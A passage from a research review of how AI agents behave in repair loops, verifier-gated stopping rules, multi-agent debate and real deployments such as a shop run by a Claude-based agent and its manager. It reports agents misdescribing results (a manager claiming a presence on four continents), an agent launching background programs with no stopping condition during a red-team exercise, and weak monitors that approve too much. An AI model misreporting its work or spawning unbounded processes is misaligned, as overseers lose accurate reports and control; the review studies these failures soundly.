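| Measured accuracy | 70.0% | 24.6% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
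| Accuracy if the first round's rates had stayed constant | 70.0% | 24.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

The first round matches by construction, but accuracy did not recover afterward. It stayed near 12%, so if the corruption rate stayed the same, the correction rate must have fallen to about 0.1. This is probably because after one round most answers followed from the altered problem and contained no sign of the original.

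The correction rate can also fall in a loop that is working well. With unaltered problems, five rounds of repair raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74% to 87.5%. This was below the 94% or so predicted from the first round's rates, because the correction rate dropped from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. The repairer presumably fixed the easy mistakes first, leaving the hard ones. The falling rate slows improvement but does no damage as long as corruption stays rare.

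Accuracy fell in six of the eight settings, rose in the normal one, and stayed flat in one where the repairer hardly changed whether answers were right. Wu and colleagues conclude that repair usually does harm under stress. That conclusion is fair, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary loops do harm.

#### Why a strong verifier didn't help

Wu and colleagues also replaced the self-judging verifier with a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning. The new verifier was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but five rounds of repair still reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 72.7% to 9.7%.

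This result is only a limited warning about strong monitors, because the loop ran all five rounds whatever the verifier decided. Even a perfect verdict couldn't protect a right answer, since the repairer rewrote it anyway. In the 500-problem run, a loop that stopped as soon as a majority of the votes accepted an answer had an accuracy of 69.0%, almost the same as with no repair, even though it used the weaker, self-judging verifier.

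The paper also warns that acceptance can rise while accuracy falls. In its equations, however, a verifier that is better than chance and has constant error rates accepts fewer answers as accuracy falls. Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls only if the verifier also gets worse, for instance because the repairer's mistakes become more convincing. There is some evidence of convincing mistakes, since 24% of the repairs that made a right answer wrong won a majority of the verifier's votes.

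### A rule for when to stop

VRR-Stop, the stopping rule in the same paper, applies the break-even condition to one answer at a time. It uses the verifier's votes and known error rates to estimate b, the probability that the current answer is right. If a repair fixes a wrong answer with probability c and breaks a right one with probability g, it changes b by (1−b) × c − b × g on average, so the rule repairs only while b is below c/(c+g).

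In the 500-problem run, the verifier accepted 36% of wrong answers and rejected 18% of right ones. Since 70% of the first answers were right, an answer with four favourable votes out of eight has a 27% chance of being right. This is just below the settling point of 29%, so the answer should be repaired under the rule. Five favourable votes raise the chance to 75%, and the loop should stop. With these figures, the rule's first decision is the same as a simple majority vote.

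| Policy in the 500-problem stress run | Final accuracy | Average rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Always five rounds | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop at a majority of votes | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop with estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| The same rule with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that VRR-Stop scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five fixed rounds of repair. The comparison with no repair is more useful, and that gain is 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. In this setting the rule helped mainly by leaving most answers alone. It also did better with estimated rates than with the true ones, probably because the estimates overstated the verifier's reliability and so ended the loop sooner. In the normal setting, where repair helps, VRR-Stop reached 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for five fixed rounds.

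The rule fails when the verifier can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3, judging its own answers, accepted 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. The estimation method relies on a gap between these two rates, and it estimated that the verifier rejected 8% of right answers when it actually rejected 61%. Rejections therefore counted as strong evidence of mistakes under the rule, so the repairs continued and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

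For such cases, the researchers propose a fallback called VRR-Guard, which keeps the original answer unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It held accuracy at 79.3% with Llama 3, and in all seven settings tested, accuracy was no more than about two points below the level without repair. However, VRR-Guard also limits the gains when repair works, reaching only 81% in the normal setting.

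Neither method is ready for a loop whose conditions change. In the run where the altered problems arrived in round three, VRR-Stop ended at 69.3%, although stopping after round two would have given 86.7%. It used rates from the first round, so it could not account for the later change. It also needs up to 300 examples for which someone already knows whether the answer was right before and after repair. A company could collect such examples for start dates in notices, but it could hardly do so for judgments such as whether a notice is clear.

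### Loops that improve, settle or drift

Code repair is the best case for repeated review, because a test suite can show exactly what went wrong. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested four models on the 32 problems they had failed most often, out of 450 from the programming site LeetCode. After each attempt, the model received the error message or a failed test with the expected and actual output. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 at the first attempt, but in a calibration run it solved 68.8% within ten rounds. The two reasoning models kept improving, while the other two often levelled off after one or two rounds.

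The loop ended as soon as a program passed every test, so it could never break a correct program. In the two-rate model, a corruption rate of zero eventually brings accuracy to 100%. The actual runs fell short of 100% because some mistakes were much harder to fix than others. In Python, the next attempt passed more tests than the previous one after 83% of runtime errors, but after only 34% of wrong answers and 19% of programs that ran too slowly. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 was effectively in a livelock even with perfectly reliable feedback, submitting ten programs in a row that were too slow, nearly all of which passed exactly the same share of the tests.

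The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers chose problems that the models had failed, so any second attempt would have solved some of them. Unlike the repair study, theirs had no control group of ten independent attempts. Zhang and Kothari also acknowledge that programs that pass the tests can contain new faults that the tests miss.

Very small models may be unable to use test feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined how such models chose their next action after seeing one fail. For a model with 360 million parameters, the failed action's share of the probability among the candidate actions rose from 9% to 86% after the model saw the failure. The error message seems to have made the action more familiar instead of discouraging the model from repeating it. Models used as agents are usually far larger, so this result is more a warning about using small models as monitors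 than about agents in general.

#### Text that settles and text that drifts

A loop can converge even when there is no right answer. In Tacheny's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote one sentence about the power of music 50 times. When instructed to make the sentence more fluent and keep its meaning, the model produced versions that each stayed close to the last, and after about 20 rounds the text remained in one narrow range of meaning. When instructed to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the model produced versions whose meaning kept jumping and never settled. Neither loop cycled among a few meanings, which is another possibility in Tacheny's classification.

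The paraphrasing loop shows that settling is not the same as improving. The model made small changes, as instructed, but nothing checked whether the result was true or better. A writer and a checker could likewise converge on a notice with the wrong start date. The experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it doesn't show how often such loops settle.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compared free-text and multiple-choice answers to the same questions. Six models reviewed their own answers for up to five rounds. In free text, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds and then levelled off or fell. The models corrected many mistakes at first, but in later rounds they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In multiple choice, they rarely changed an answer, so they kept most of their right answers and most of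 their wrong ones.

In terms of the two-rate model, both rates were small with multiple choice, and accuracy changed slowly. With free text, both rates were larger at first, and then the corruption rate grew. This is the most relevant evidence that rates can worsen without anyone tampering with the task. It conflicts with the nearly constant rates that Yang and colleagues found over the same number of rounds. The results may differ because the models in the later study saw all their earlier answers, whereas Yang's saw only the latest one. A growing record of old attempts gives a model more material to confuse with the question. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different prompts and tasks.

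### What separates loops that improve from loops that degrade

Loops that improved had some way to protect answers that were already right. The code loop stopped at the first program to pass, the perfect verifier in Yang and colleagues' experiment kept every right answer, and the normal repair loop made only 2% of right answers wrong. The worst declines came when a repairer had to rewrite every answer in every round and worked from a false version of the problem. A designer who can take only one precaution should therefore make sure the loop can stop with a good answer or return to an earlier one.

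Protection alone keeps accuracy from falling, but to raise it, the reviewer needs information or ability that the writer lacked. A failed test supplies information, and so does a solution from a better model, as Mistral's jump from 35% to 85% shows. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, similarly found that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback exists, and that no study had shown success on general tasks when the only feedback came from a prompted language model.

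The newer results weaken that conclusion somewhat. The normal repair loop gained 13.5 points without any external check, and o3-mini gained a few points by reviewing its own work. Results also depend heavily on the method. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 improved by up to 20 points on four of six tests with a method called Self-Refine, but lost up to 25 points on all six with a version of another method, Reflexion. An external check is therefore the safest source of improvement, but a loop without one can still help if the writer makes many mistakes that a second look would catch.

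*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) presents a method for controlling how a model corrects errors. The method classifies each error, gives the model instructions for that type of error, and stops when the answer seems stable. On the researchers' own set of 440 reasoning tasks, it reached 79.8% accuracy, 6.2 percentage points above the best other method, and reduced harmful over-correction by 41%. The approach is promising because it measures over-correction, but a benchmark designed along with a method is likely to favour that method.

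### From self-review to a second agent

Most of this evidence comes from models that reviewed their own work, as in the studies by Liu and Meng, Yang and colleagues, and Rahmani and colleagues. In the repair study, the verifier and the repairer had separate prompts but were usually the same model. Reitich's are the main experiments on correction rates in which two different models influenced each other's answers.

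The same accounting works for a second agent or a whole team, because it only counts answers before and after a step. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) applies it to teams of agents that began with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and were five times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. If those rates persisted, five out of six answers would end up wrong.

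The measured rates carry over much less well. A separate checker may catch errors that a writer misses in its own work, which would raise the correction rate. It may also be less knowledgeable than the writer and argue confidently for a mistake, which would raise the corruption rate. Reitich's two models showed both effects, depending only on which one read the other's solutions. A company therefore has to test its checker with the specific writer it will check to find out whether it helps.

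These experiments also gave the writer no way to argue with the checker. The reviewer or the tests supplied feedback and the model revised, but it could not dispute an objection and make the checker defend or withdraw it. Letting the writer reply might protect correct answers, since a writer with good evidence could refuse to change the start date. It might also let a stubborn writer persuade the checker to drop a valid objection. Either way, the rates would depend on what each agent had said in earlier rounds, and the two-rate model is least reliable when they do.

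## Experiments on how errors spread in groups of agents

When three or more language-model agents read one another's answers and revise their own, the group usually ends up about as accurate as if every agent had worked alone. But the agents agree more, including on wrong answers.

Most of the evidence comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning and answer again, for a fixed number of rounds. The majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer. Each agent's answer can therefore affect the answers it reads in later rounds. The most useful experiments have a control group whose agents get the same number of attempts but never see one another's answers.

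### How often agents abandon right answers

A control run without peers matters because agents often change their answers without any pressure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and studied the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then reconsidered its answer in three separate runs, one without peers, one with its peers' answers and one with their answers and reasoning.

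The agents first gave 1,918 right answers to these questions. When asked to reconsider alone, as a control, they changed 452 of them (24%). Of the remaining 1,466, they changed 295 (20%) when they saw their peers' answers. More than half of the changes that followed the peers' answers came from agents that also changed their answer when alone, so without the control, conformity would have looked much more common than it was.

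Peers also helped agents correct mistakes. In 920 cases, an agent kept a wrong answer when alone and had at least one peer with the right one. Seeing the peers' answers led the agent to correct its own in 349 of these cases (38%). In another 891 cases, no peer had a right answer to copy. After adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents switched from wrong to right 33% of the time when they could, and from right to wrong 24% of the time.

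This advantage did not carry over to the group's majority vote. Majority-vote accuracy on all 4,900 questions rose from 76.2% to 77.35% whether agents reconsidered alone or exchanged reasoning. The exchange produced correct group answers to 107 questions that the group got wrong after reconsidering alone, and the reverse happened on another 107. It also used 57% more text than reconsidering alone.

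The abandonment rate also varies widely between models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three-round debates among ten copies of a small model, on arithmetic problems with large numbers and on university-level exam questions.

| Model and test | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Group accuracy with debate | Group accuracy when agents revised alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
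| Qwen2.5, arithmetic | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, arithmetic | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3, arithmetic | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5, exam | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1, exam | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3, exam | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Debate was worse than solitary revision in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The 70% for Ministral is probably inflated, because many of the "abandoned" answers may have been cut off. Agents had a limit of 350 tokens (word fragments) on the arithmetic problems, and Ministral's answers got longer when it read its peers. The same limit had made 82% of its answers to the exam questions unusable, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 for those questions but kept it at 350 for arithmetic.

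### When peers help

Hao and colleagues also tested how an agent responds to majorities by setting its four peers' answers. The last row of the table shows, for comparison, agents that copy a peer at random.

| Peers with the right answer | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 5.6% | 14.0% | 61.2% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy from copying a random peer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

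The agents followed the majority more often than its share of peers would predict. They did worse than copying a peer at random when one peer in four was right, and better when three were. If they responded the same way in later rounds, this positive feedback would move a group towards unanimity on whichever side began ahead, which helps only if that side is right. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, similarly found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it.

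A peer, like a single reviewer, is more useful if it knows things the agent doesn't. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, had two different models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, answer 266 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Each model then answered again after reading the other's reasoning. Phi-3 corrected 37 of its 45 wrong answers (82%) and changed 6 of its 221 right answers to wrong ones (3%). Gemma 2, which had more right answers at first, corrected 14 of 21 wrong answers (67%) and changed 10 of 245 right answers to wrong ones (4%). On the networking questions, Gemma 2 corrected only five answers and got six wrong that it had first answered correctly.

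These rates are much better than those from debates among copies of one model. But Sakib and Das had no control in which each model tried again alone, and the GPT-4o results suggest that a second attempt would have changed many answers anyway.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments don't test runtime monitoring. Sakib and Das define a monitor that would measure how much the agents' reasoning differs before they settle on an answer, but they never compare runs with and without it. They added a third model, Llama 3.2, to judge the two revised answers. It got 250 questions right, compared with 252 for Phi-3's revised answers and 249 for Gemma 2's, so the judge made no clear difference.

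### Agreement on a shared mistake

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model debated for three rounds, or for twelve on a subset of 600 questions, while control groups revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Compared with a vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama 3.1. Llama also did better with debate than when revising alone, which lowered its accuracy.

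However, all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often than in the control groups, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups.

Batra and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent voters,

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. If the agents' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and so is n. On questions that began with a disagreement, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, and between 1.70 and 2.10 in the control groups. The agreement of three agents after a long debate is therefore hardly better evidence than the answer of one.

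By round twelve, few agents still changed their answers. The group had settled, so this failure is neither oscillation nor growth. It is similar to that of the two monitors whose concern scores rose to the top of the scale and stayed there. A safeguard that looks for repeated changes or rising costs would miss it, because the group appears to have finished its work.

A simple rule shows why three agents tend to settle on one answer. Suppose an agent changes its answer only if both of its peers agree on a different one. In a group split two to one, each member of the majority has a peer who agrees with it and keeps its answer, while the third agent switches. The group is unanimous after one round, whether or not the answer is right. By contrast, two agents that each adopted the other's answer would swap answers forever. Real groups of three followed the rule fairly closely. When a group that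 had been split two to one became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

An agent's written reasons may not explain why it gave way to its peers. Batra and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent changed its answer, and made it answer right after reading its peers, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent already chose the new answer it would later give, compared with 13% to 35% of changes in the control groups. The models therefore wrote many of the arguments in the transcripts after they had settled on an answer.

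The peers' reasoning still mattered, usually more than their bare answers, so a plausible false argument is dangerous. Hao and colleagues tested models on questions they had selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no argument and 87% of the time when it gave a convincing one. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

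It isn't clear whether better models resist other agents' errors more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a larger version of Qwen2.5 also followed the majority more than any small model did. But the two newer models in the test of false arguments were swayed much less than GPT-4o, so size is probably not the only factor.

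### How the connections affect the spread

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and recorded the share of agents that had adopted it. In chains built with two common agent frameworks, this share rose in steps as the claim passed from one agent to the next.

Denser connections expose each agent to the same error several times. In the paper's model, every neighbour that has adopted the error gives an agent another chance to adopt it. If that chance is 30% per neighbour, an agent with one such neighbour has a 30% risk, and an agent with three has a risk of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. As with the chains of problem reports, a single error spreads rapidly at first above a certain threshold. In a group of fixed size, the spread must stop once every agent has adopted the error, so it ends in a shared mistake rather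 than endless growth.

Removing some connections between agents may not be enough to stop errors from spreading. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen2.5 agent read only two peers instead of nine, the rate at which agents adopted the most common answer fell only from 73% to 69% on arithmetic and from 86% to 77% on the exam questions. Debate still did no better than having each agent revise its answer alone.

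#### What the 17-fold error amplification measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of agent arrangements. People often cite it for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Both figures are unchanged in the latest version, which covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, up from 180. The agents used tools for work such as financial analysis, web research and software repair, and each group had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

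*Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* group, a coordinator assigns work and reviews the results. *Decentralised* agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* group has both a coordinator and messages between peers.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
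| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the second. Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as an estimate, from the text in the agents' logs, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. It cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so even a group that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often. They give the ratio of failure rates separately, as roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their average completion rates imply.

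Both ratios compare a whole run by a group with a whole run by one agent, so neither is a loop gain. A ratio of 17.2 doesn't mean that an error grows 17-fold on each trip round a loop. Independent agents don't form a loop, because they never read one another's work.

The figure of 17.2 is also hard to reconcile with its own definition. Kim and colleagues report no coordination failures among independent agents, which had nothing to coordinate, and these agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The amplification measure also didn't significantly predict success by itself. The completion rates and a direct count of factual errors are better evidence. Groups whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

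The type of task affected results more than how the agents were arranged. Central coordination raised the completion rate from 35% to 63% on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate research questions. It lowered the rate from 57% to 28% on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, partly because the agents used their shared budget on messages. More connections also led to more coordination failures, such as misread messages, which had a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups and 1.8% in centralised ones.

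### Why short debates are a poor test of long-running supervision

A debate with a fixed number of agents, rounds and possible answers can't generate ever more work. The agents can't file new objections that each need several reviewers, and a multiple-choice answer can't get larger. Kim and colleagues studied more open-ended tasks, but a budget ended every run. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether mutual supervision makes work multiply.

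These debate experiments would also miss most slow oscillations. The agents always read the latest answers, whereas a real monitor may respond to work that is several steps old. With a delay of five steps, one full oscillation can take about 22 steps, so even a twelve-round debate would end too early to show it.

The agents also had no power to block a peer's work, restart it or report it to a person, and no history carried over from one question to the next. Agents that supervise one another for weeks may accumulate disputes and learn which objections their peers tend to accept.

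The early convergence is more likely to carry over to long-running agents, because it needs only a few rounds. But these agents also receive new evidence, such as complaints from customers who were charged the new price too early. None of these experiments tested whether a group that has agreed on the wrong start date would reopen the question after such a complaint.

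## Surveys and case reports of AI agents in use

Nobody has measured how often AI agents in everyday use get stuck in loops with one another. Two large studies come closest, one classifying failures in recorded runs of multi-agent systems and the other searching published source code for loops without a limit. Case reports give more detail, but some of the best-known incidents were shorter or are less certain than early accounts suggested.

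### How common loops are

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied *traces*, complete logs of what the agents in a run wrote and did. Human experts read a sample of traces and sorted the failures they found into 14 kinds, a list known as MAST. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building multi-agent systems.

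The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.88 among the human experts and 0.77 between the language model and the humans. Both values are high for judgments of this sort, so the labels are reasonably reliable. Four of the 14 kinds matter most for loops and supervision.

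| Kind of failure | Share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step that is already done | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Repeated steps and missed stopping conditions together make up 28% of the failures. The shares for all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, so they are percentages of failures rather than of runs, and a run with five failures counts five times. The percentage of runs that got stuck may therefore differ from 28%.

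A repeated step also needn't involve a second agent or do any harm. For example, a writing agent is right to run a word counter after every draft. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. If that pattern holds for other tasks, counting repeated steps is a poor way to tell whether an agent is stuck.

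The figures are probably also out of date, because most of the models in the MAST traces date from 2023 to early 2025. Weaker models seem to loop more. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of single agents, 43% of the failures of EuroLLM-9B, a small model, were runs that hit the step limit, while the stronger models mostly failed by producing a wrong result. Better models may therefore have made simple looping rarer, but people now give them longer tasks, which leave more time for a loop to develop.

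Weak verification may be the more lasting problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled 3,211 failed runs and concluded that failures of repair, verification and agreement mattered more than the agents' first mistakes. A third of the runs included an "anchor-driven recovery failure", which apparently means that the agents kept to an earlier answer when they tried to recover. This fits the debate experiments, in which groups settled early on a shared mistake. Larger groups also made more contributions that added little, which appeared in 14.7% of the failed runs with seven agents, against a baseline of 4.4%.

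#### Searching source code for loops without a limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops before they happen. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads the source code of an agent project without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, limits and exits.
2. It connects these into a graph and finds every circle, meaning a set of steps from which the program can return to where it started.
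3. It keeps the circles that could repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to a stored conversation.
4. It discards every circle that an effective limit covers, such as a maximum number of turns.

The translation is necessary because developers often don't write these loops explicitly. In many frameworks, a developer only has to put two agents in a chat and the framework passes messages back and forth between them, so an ordinary code checker would not detect any repetition.

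A limit is effective only if it covers the whole loop. If the writer agent may take at most ten steps per draft but the checker can send back any number of drafts, each draft will end on time but the exchange can still go on forever. Hou and colleagues also don't count an exit as a limit if it depends on what the model writes, since an agent that stops only when it declares itself finished may never do so.

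The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and found 340 candidate loops. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, or about one in 140 of those scanned.

| Type of loop without an effective limit | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
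| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Circle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages fed back into the program | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Most of these loops can occur with a single agent. Unlimited chats between agents account for a fifth of the findings. The rarest type includes loops in which an evaluator sends work back, the arrangement most like a writer and a checker.

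One confirmed loop was in a virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA published as a template. The program calls a model, and if the reply contains neither text nor a request to use a tool, it adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one lengthens the conversation, which makes the next call more expensive. A good model rarely returns many empty replies in a row, so this loop may never have run for long. But an outsider who found an input that reliably produced empty replies could run up a large bill for the owner.

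The count of 68 is probably too low. Hou and colleagues checked 239 further alerts from two other methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, some of them in conversations between agents. In two repeat runs on the same candidates, the filter let through only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. IAL-Scan also covers only Python projects built with any of eight frameworks.

#### What neither study measures

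Neither study shows what fraction of a company's notices would get stuck if it used a writer and a checker. MAST counts failures on test tasks such as programming and mathematics, and its percentages exclude successful runs. IAL-Scan identifies loops that could run forever, but doesn't show whether any did. Its figure of one in 140 also isn't a rate for mutual supervision, since many of the projects have only one agent.

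IAL-Scan and MAST also miss much of what happens when a loop stays within its limit. If a writer and a checker are limited to ten rounds and use all ten on every notice without improving it, IAL-Scan finds nothing wrong. Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of livelock because source code doesn't reveal it. MAST would probably record it as repetition, but wouldn't distinguish it from useful repetition.

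*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents cost their users more than intended, and quotes a GitHub report for each. The largest single loss was about $2,150.

Khan also sorted a wider set of 110 entries, including feature requests and known design gaps, by what drove up the cost. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries. Another 11 involved an agent that assigned work to other agents. These groupings are rough, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.44).

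Khan searched specifically for cost problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common they are, as Khan acknowledges. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering them for cost complaints and found possible cases in 12, so overruns are not confined to a few badly built projects. But public bug reports leave out incidents that companies kept private, which could include larger ones.

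### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put one agent in charge of another at a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, built on Anthropic's model Claude, ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, built on the same model.

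Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Claudius had to report back in their shared chat channel. Supervision was formally one-way, but the two agents formed a loop by answering each other's messages.

Staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash celebrated an "ultimate final achievement" after what it said was 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". Each message announced an ending but also gave the other agent something new to answer. The praise escalated into talk of "eternal transcendence", a clear case of positive feedback.

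The messages also misdescribed the business. Cash claimed that the shop had a presence on four continents, but its vending machines were never in more than three cities, in the United States and Britain. The agents spent the night in a livelock, exchanging messages without advancing the shop's business.

Anthropic compares these chats to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it described in its documentation for Claude 4. An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. If two copies of a model share such a tendency, each one's replies push the other further in that direction. Using a different model as manager might have broken the pattern, but Anthropic didn't report trying this.

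#### The manager that mostly agreed

Cash was also a weak monitor during working hours. It refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Some requests may have deserved approval, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient. Its effect on the shop's income is stronger evidence. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and store credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

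The shop became profitable in the second phase, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, the agent managing Claudius. It is impossible to tell from the results whether Cash helped, because Anthropic also introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions. The company gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. That rule gave Claudius an external check, whereas Cash had "many of the deficiencies and blind spots" of Claudius itself.

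A proposed onion contract illustrates these shared blind spots. An employee asked to lock in a price for a large delivery in January. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash, the second agent, called the idea brilliant but added no new information. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract.

More forceful instructions eventually stopped most of the night-time chatter. Anthropic doesn't say what the instructions were or how long they worked, so this is encouraging but thin evidence that prompts can damp such a loop. A prompt could well stop two agents from rambling yet leave the manager just as agreeable.

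### Two agents told to answer each other

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported loop between agents, which began as a false alarm. The team gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and invited 20 researchers to try to make them misbehave. When two of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, their owner panicked and took down one of them, called Flux. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more.

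The owner's mistake is understandable because a log full of quick replies looks much the same whether the agents are in a true loop or someone else keeps prompting them. A true loop continues without outside input, so the owner could have tested for one by asking everyone else to stay silent for a few minutes. Shutting down an agent stops the messages in either case, so it doesn't show what caused them. An automatic monitor that counted messages would have made the same error.

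#### Four attempts to cause a loop

The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose, using Flux and another agent, Ash. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, with growing pauses between checks, and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into the same file that it was monitoring, so that each check would cause a change. Ash started two background programs to do this and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had any condition for stopping.
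3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a further question.

The last attempt became known as an infinite loop. Early reports said that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Shapira and colleagues now say, both in their report and on the project's website, that the exchange lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. They built the website partly to check each case against the original logs, so the shorter figure is more reliable.

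The correction matters because these agents ended the exchange without human help, whereas two simple programs instructed to answer every message with a question would continue forever. However, scheduled jobs often failed on this system before an upgrade on 10 February, so the setup wasn't a good test of how long a loop can last. Even by the original figures, the exchange was slow and cheap. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, and would cost less than a dollar in total at typical prices.

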